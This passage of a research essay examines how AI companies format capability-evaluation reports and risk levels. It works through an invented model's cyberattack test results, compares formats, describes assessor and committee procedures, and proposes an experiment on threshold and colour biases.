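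Clemen and Ulu call their evidence that such a correction works preliminary, and the correction could easily give wrong results for rare events. The weights in Ding and Feldman's replication ranged from 0.04 to 0.47. If the assessor's weight for the question about Critical were actually 0.2, the answer would be 12.4%, and a correction based on a weight of 0.3 would change it to an impossible −3.7%.

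A simpler check is to show different people different lists of levels. If half of a panel saw four levels and the other half saw three, as in the earlier example, their average answers for "High or above" would be 22% and 27%. Averaging the two would not help, because both lists push the answer well above the 10% that the evidence supports. The gap between them is more useful, because it can be used to estimate how much weight people give to an even split across the levels, as it was with Ding and Feldman's data. But detecting a five-point gap can take hundreds of people per group, and an AI company's panel might have a dozen. Asking for a percentage without a list, as METR suggested, still leaves answers to yes-or-no questions pulled toward 50%.

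### The formats compared

The table leaves out the proposals that nobody has tested. "Hypothetical" means that people made a choice with no real consequences.

| Format | Bias or error addressed | People tested | Effect | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix instead of text | Misjudging differences between risks | 1,426 UK adults | No significant gain | Comprehension; hypothetical choices did not change |
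| Labels of 1 to 625 instead of 1 to 5 | Misjudging differences between levels | 1,273 UK adults | 10.4 of 18 right, up from 7.6 | Comprehension; hypothetical choices did not change |
| Range beside each word | Misreading verbal ratings | Almost 11,000 responses | 40% correct, up from 27% | Comprehension |
| Definitions that match everyday use | Misreading verbal ratings | Australian and British samples | About 40% correct, up from 26% | Comprehension |
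| Seven equal bins instead of three | Loss of detail | 1,832 forecasters | Median loss of accuracy 1.2%, down from 7.3% | Accuracy, after simulated rounding |
| Numerical probabilities for readers | Vague estimates | National security professionals | Less support for risky actions | Hypothetical decisions |
| Telling readers the sender's incentives | Slanted messages | 500 online receivers | Readers still adjusted too little | Paid estimates |
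| Fading intervals | Boundary effect | 113 researchers | Drop in confidence of 0.15, down from 0.29 | Confidence |
| Programmes side by side | Weak response to impact | US federal officials | Elasticity of 0.59, up from 0.33 | Hypothetical funding decisions |
| Cost per person affected | Weak response to impact | US federal officials | Elasticity of 0.53, up from 0.33 | Hypothetical funding decisions |
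| Chart instead of text | Effect of positive or negative wording | 1,406 Italian politicians | No significant reduction | Hypothetical decisions on fees |
| Subtracting the even split | Partition dependence | People estimating probabilities | Preliminary evidence of a benefit | Estimates |

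## A recommended format for evaluation reports

A company could use one summary page to combine several formats that helped readers in other fields, though the combination is untested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists how to present AI risk estimates as an unsolved problem. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies free to experiment, since it accepts a probability distribution, a risk matrix, or even a single word such as "moderate" or "critical".

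### One model, two summary pages

Suppose that a company tests an invented model, Larch 4, on 200 simulated attacks on company networks. It has already set its threshold for High at a success rate of 60%. Larch 4 succeeds in 112 attacks, or 56%. A conventional summary might look like this, with the level in a green box:

> **Larch 4: cybersecurity**
>
> **BELOW HIGH**
>
> Larch 4 does not meet the threshold for High capability. Standard safeguards apply, and leadership has approved the model for release.

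The recommended page has no colours and puts the level last:

| Larch 4: cybersecurity | |
|---|---|
| Result | 112 successes in 200 simulated attacks, or 56% (95% confidence interval: 49–63%). Larch 3 succeeded in 41%. |
| Distance to threshold | 4 percentage points below the threshold of 60%. The interval extends past it. |
| Forecast for the next six months, with better tools | Chance of a success rate of at least 50%: 95%. At least 60%: 55%. At least 70%: 10%. At least 80%: below 1%. Individual assessors' answers for "at least 60%" ranged from 30% to 75%. |
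| Reasons for more concern | Testers had only two weeks to build tools for the model. Better tools raised Larch 3's success rate by 5 points in the three months after release. |
| Reasons for less concern | The simulated networks had no security staff watching for intruders. |
| Disagreement | Two of the nine assessors thought the evidence justified High. |
| What would have changed the level | 120 or more successes. |
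| Level and rule | Below High. A model with a success rate of 60% or more needs High safeguards before release. Larch 4 needs standard safeguards. |

Both pages report the same model, level and decision, but a director who saw only the first might relax too much. People in the radon experiment seemed to do this when their result was just under the action level. If the 200 attacks are a fair sample of similar attacks, there is about a 13% chance that Larch 4's true success rate is at least 60%. The 55% forecast is higher because it also accounts for better tools.

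Several rows come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria include reporting confidence intervals, a forecast for the next three to six months, any notable disagreements, the results that would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered those conditions before testing. However, the sample conclusion gives the model's category, "Medium Risk", before the evidence. Putting the level last should make readers less likely to interpret the evidence in light of the label.

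Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47% under standard conditions and 64% with better tools, more time and the best of five attempts. With a threshold of 60%, the testing conditions alone would determine the model's risk level.

The forecast has several cut points because a single category would leave out most of what the assessors think. For example, two models could each have a 55% chance of reaching 60%, while one had a much better chance than the other of reaching 80%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes a similar argument against asking for only one category.

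The page gives Larch 3's score because officials responded more strongly to differences in impact when they saw two programmes side by side. It leaves out Larch 3's level because that could anchor readers' judgment. Even the score could contribute to the "ratcheting" effect that McCaslin and colleagues warn of, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one while the absolute danger keeps growing.

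Larch 4's page doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because you can't derive one from a success rate on simulated attacks. A company that has a defensible estimate should include it, with a range. If a company calls the remaining risk "very low", it should put the numbers it means next to that phrase.

### Steps for assessors

The forecasts on the page should come from people who first made up their own minds. A suitable procedure already exists, called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Adapted to risk levels, it has four steps:

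1. Before anyone proposes a level, each assessor studies the results and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
2. The assessors see one another's answers and reasons, along with any proposed level, and discuss them.
3. Each assessor privately gives a second estimate. They don't have to agree.
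4. A coordinator averages the second estimates and keeps the first ones on file.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people use the procedure to forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a destructive starfish. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after discussion, 36 became more accurate. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it. All the groups followed the same procedure, so some of the gain may have come from answering twice. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, which is a reason to average the estimates of a varied group instead of deferring to its most senior member.

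In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts used IDEA to estimate how models with different test scores would affect attacks. One ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so a company with a release date would probably have to limit the procedure to a few important quantities.

It is harder to decide whether assessors should give an estimate before they see the proposed level. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and one of its three ratings was wrong.

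| | Judged first | Saw the rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct when the rating was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong rating | 43% | 34% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases with a correct rating | 35% | 63% |

People who made a judgment before seeing the rating did much better when the rating was wrong, but they lost most of that advantage after seeing it. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. When the rating was right, people did better if they saw it first.

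An AI company would therefore lose much of the benefit of private estimates if it let the final discussion replace them. It should report the average estimate from before the discussion beside the average from after it. The committee could then ask about any large gap, which might have arisen because the proposed level biased people or because the discussion brought out good arguments.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much the order matters. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers were less easily misled if they answered before seeing the AI's advice, though people who commit to an answer may also resist good advice. A trial with doctors, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no significant difference between those who saw an AI system's advice before forming an opinion (average score 85%) and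 those who saw it afterwards (82%). Doctors without the advice averaged 75%. Judging first may therefore matter most when the proposed level is likely to be wrong.

The questions should be neutral and let assessors enter any percentage, as METR recommended after Anthropic's staff survey. A company can also use a second partition to check for bias. Each assessor could first divide probability between "below 60%" and "60% or above", and a week later among "below 40%", "40–49%", "50–59%" and "60% or above". Splitting probability evenly across the categories gives the top one 50% the first time and 25% the second. An assessor who gives this even split a weight of 0.3 would lower their estimate for "60% or above" by 7.5 points.

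Because each person answers both questions, about 16 assessors would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting that change, if individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, so finding no change would not prove there was no bias.

### A step for committees

A committee that compares its possible responses straight away may favour one because it is in the middle. Members could instead judge each response on its own before comparing them.

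MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* describes a similar method for company boards. Board members rate each aspect of a proposed deal on its own evidence, first individually and then as a group, and discuss the deal as a whole only after rating every aspect. The idea comes from job interviews. In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six separate traits. The average score predicted performance better than an overall impression did, and adding an intuitive rating, made after the scoring, improved the prediction further.

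For Larch 4, each committee member would receive three sheets, one for each possible response (standard safeguards, extra safeguards and a pause). On each sheet, they would estimate the chance that someone uses the model in a serious attack despite that response and how much useful work the response would delay. They would also say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They would compare the responses only after everyone had completed all the sheets.

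Members could still be drawn to a middle response during that final comparison, but their sheets would make this easier to notice. If a member had written that extra safeguards would leave too much risk, but supported them after a colleague proposed cancelling the model, the chair could ask what had changed. Rating whole responses separately adapts the board method, which rates different aspects of one proposal. MIT Sloan Management Review cautions that even the original method's quantitative effects will take years to assess.

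### How well the evidence supports each recommendation

In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the effect of the step or format in another field. "Inferred" means the expected effect follows from a known bias or related experiments, and "untested" means only reasoning supports it.

| Recommendation | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| If a chart shows the uncertainty, let it fade out at the ends | Tested | The boundary effect shrank but remained large |
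| Show the previous model's result | Tested | Officials judged imaginary programmes, not risks |
| State the distance to the threshold | Untested | Might draw more attention to the line |
| Give probabilities at several cut points | Inferred | Forecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their answers, but nobody tested readers |
| Leave out colours | Inferred | Colour helped some people understand medical results |
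| List reasons for more and less concern | Untested | The choice of reasons could itself mislead |
| Put the level last, beside its rule | Untested | Readers may skip to the end |
| Make private estimates before discussion | Tested | No comparison group without discussion |
| Make private estimates before seeing the proposed level | Tested, with mixed results | Can reduce accuracy when the level is right |
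| Allow any percentage | Inferred | Answers to yes-or-no questions may still drift toward 50% |
| Use neutral wording | Inferred | Nobody has measured the effect in an AI company |
| Repeat a question with a second partition | Inferred | People may remember their first answer |
| Judge each response separately before comparing them | Inferred | The evidence comes mainly from hiring |

### The case for sharp levels

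A company that went further and published only the evidence, without any levels, would lose a way to commit itself in advance. Anthropic calls its early policy an "internal forcing function" because it made safeguards a condition of launching a model. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. Without a fixed requirement, managers could have kept putting off that work to build the next product.

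*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that thresholds give developers and regulators time to prepare, and that safety decisions may become more ad hoc without them. It also explains why AI companies can't easily use numerical limits on risk the way aviation regulators do. Aviation has long accident records and well-understood types of failure, while AI could fail in ways nobody has seen before. A figure such as "0.03% a year" might therefore look like a measurement even if it was mostly a guess.

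Clear thresholds also let outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A common problem was wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to act "as appropriate".

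These are good reasons to keep a sharp rule, but the description of the evidence doesn't have to be sharp too. On the recommended page, the 60% threshold is as binding as before, and the rows above it describe a model close to that threshold. The numbers in those rows are either counts or forecasts reported with the assessors' disagreements, so readers can see how precise they are.

The separation also makes the rule easier to criticise. Because the company's rule has no safety margin, Larch 4 was not subject to High safeguards, even though its true success rate could well be above the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins, and the EU's code requires them, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave them out.

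For example, the company could require High safeguards whenever there was at least a 5% chance that the true rate was 60% or more. In a test of 200 attacks, a model would then have to score 54% or lower to avoid High safeguards. If the company also added a five-point margin for better tools, the limit would be 49%. Larch 4 would need High safeguards under either limit, and both are as easy to check as the old one.

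Separating the evidence from the rule doesn't solve every problem. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can contain an unstated judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Setting a threshold at 60% implies that the danger from a model at 59% is tolerable with standard safeguards, even if no one has worked out what that danger is. Incentives can also still affect grading. Eight more successes would have made Larch 4 High, so strict grading of eight doubtful cases could have decided the level. Graders who don't know the running total would have less opportunity to influence the result in this way.

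A new layout also can't make weak tests informative. If results were as ambiguous as Anthropic's were in biology, a good page would show that uncertainty, but the company would still have to decide what to do.

### An experiment on evaluation staff and officials

Researchers could use Larch 4 to find out how much the format matters. All participants would read the same full test results and learn that a computer had chosen the number of levels, the colours and the threshold at random. The report would come in eight versions, which combine three differences:

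- It has either three levels (Below High, High, Critical) or four (Low, Medium, High, Critical).
- It shows the level in grey or in a colour that matches its severity.
- The threshold for High is at 53% or 59%, so that Larch 4's score of 56% is three points above it or three points below it.

Participants would then estimate the chance that Larch 4 could break into a typical company's network without human help, and the chance that its successor will be rated High or above. Finally, they would say which safeguards Larch 4 needs. The researchers should register these questions and their own predictions in advance.

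| Difference | Answer to compare | Prediction if the format biases readers |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels instead of four | Chance that the successor is High or above | About five points higher |
| Threshold at 53% instead of 59% | Chance that Larch 4 could break in | Higher |
| Colour instead of grey | Chance that Larch 4 could break in | A larger gap between the two threshold positions |

If the threshold's position affects only readers' answers about safeguards, they are separating the rule from the evidence. If it also affects their estimates of the chance of a break-in, they are showing a boundary effect.

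With 150 people per version (1,200 in all), the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of the number of levels, even if answers varied as much as they did for the question about the job applicant. It could also detect a threshold effect of 0.16 standard deviations, well below the 0.43 that Wang found when the cut-off for cupcakes moved. The effect of colour would be harder to detect because it is a difference between two gaps. Colour would have to widen the gap by about a third of a standard deviation for the study to detect it, and detecting an effect half that size would take about 4,800 people.

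Recruiting officials would be slow but possible. The survey of American local government had a response rate of 0.7%, and at that rate researchers would need to invite about 143,000 officials to recruit 1,000. Evaluation staff are much scarcer, so each should read reports on four different models, two with the threshold just above the score and two with it just below. If a person's answers about different models have a correlation of 0.5, 200 staff would be enough to detect a threshold effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. Some staff might guess the study's purpose after the second report, so the researchers should also analyse answers to the first report separately.

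The next study should compare the two summary pages for Larch 4, with the full results attached to both and the threshold again at 53% or 59%. The recommended page would be better if moving the threshold changed its readers' estimates of danger less than those of the other page's readers, and if its readers identified the safeguards the rule required just as accurately.
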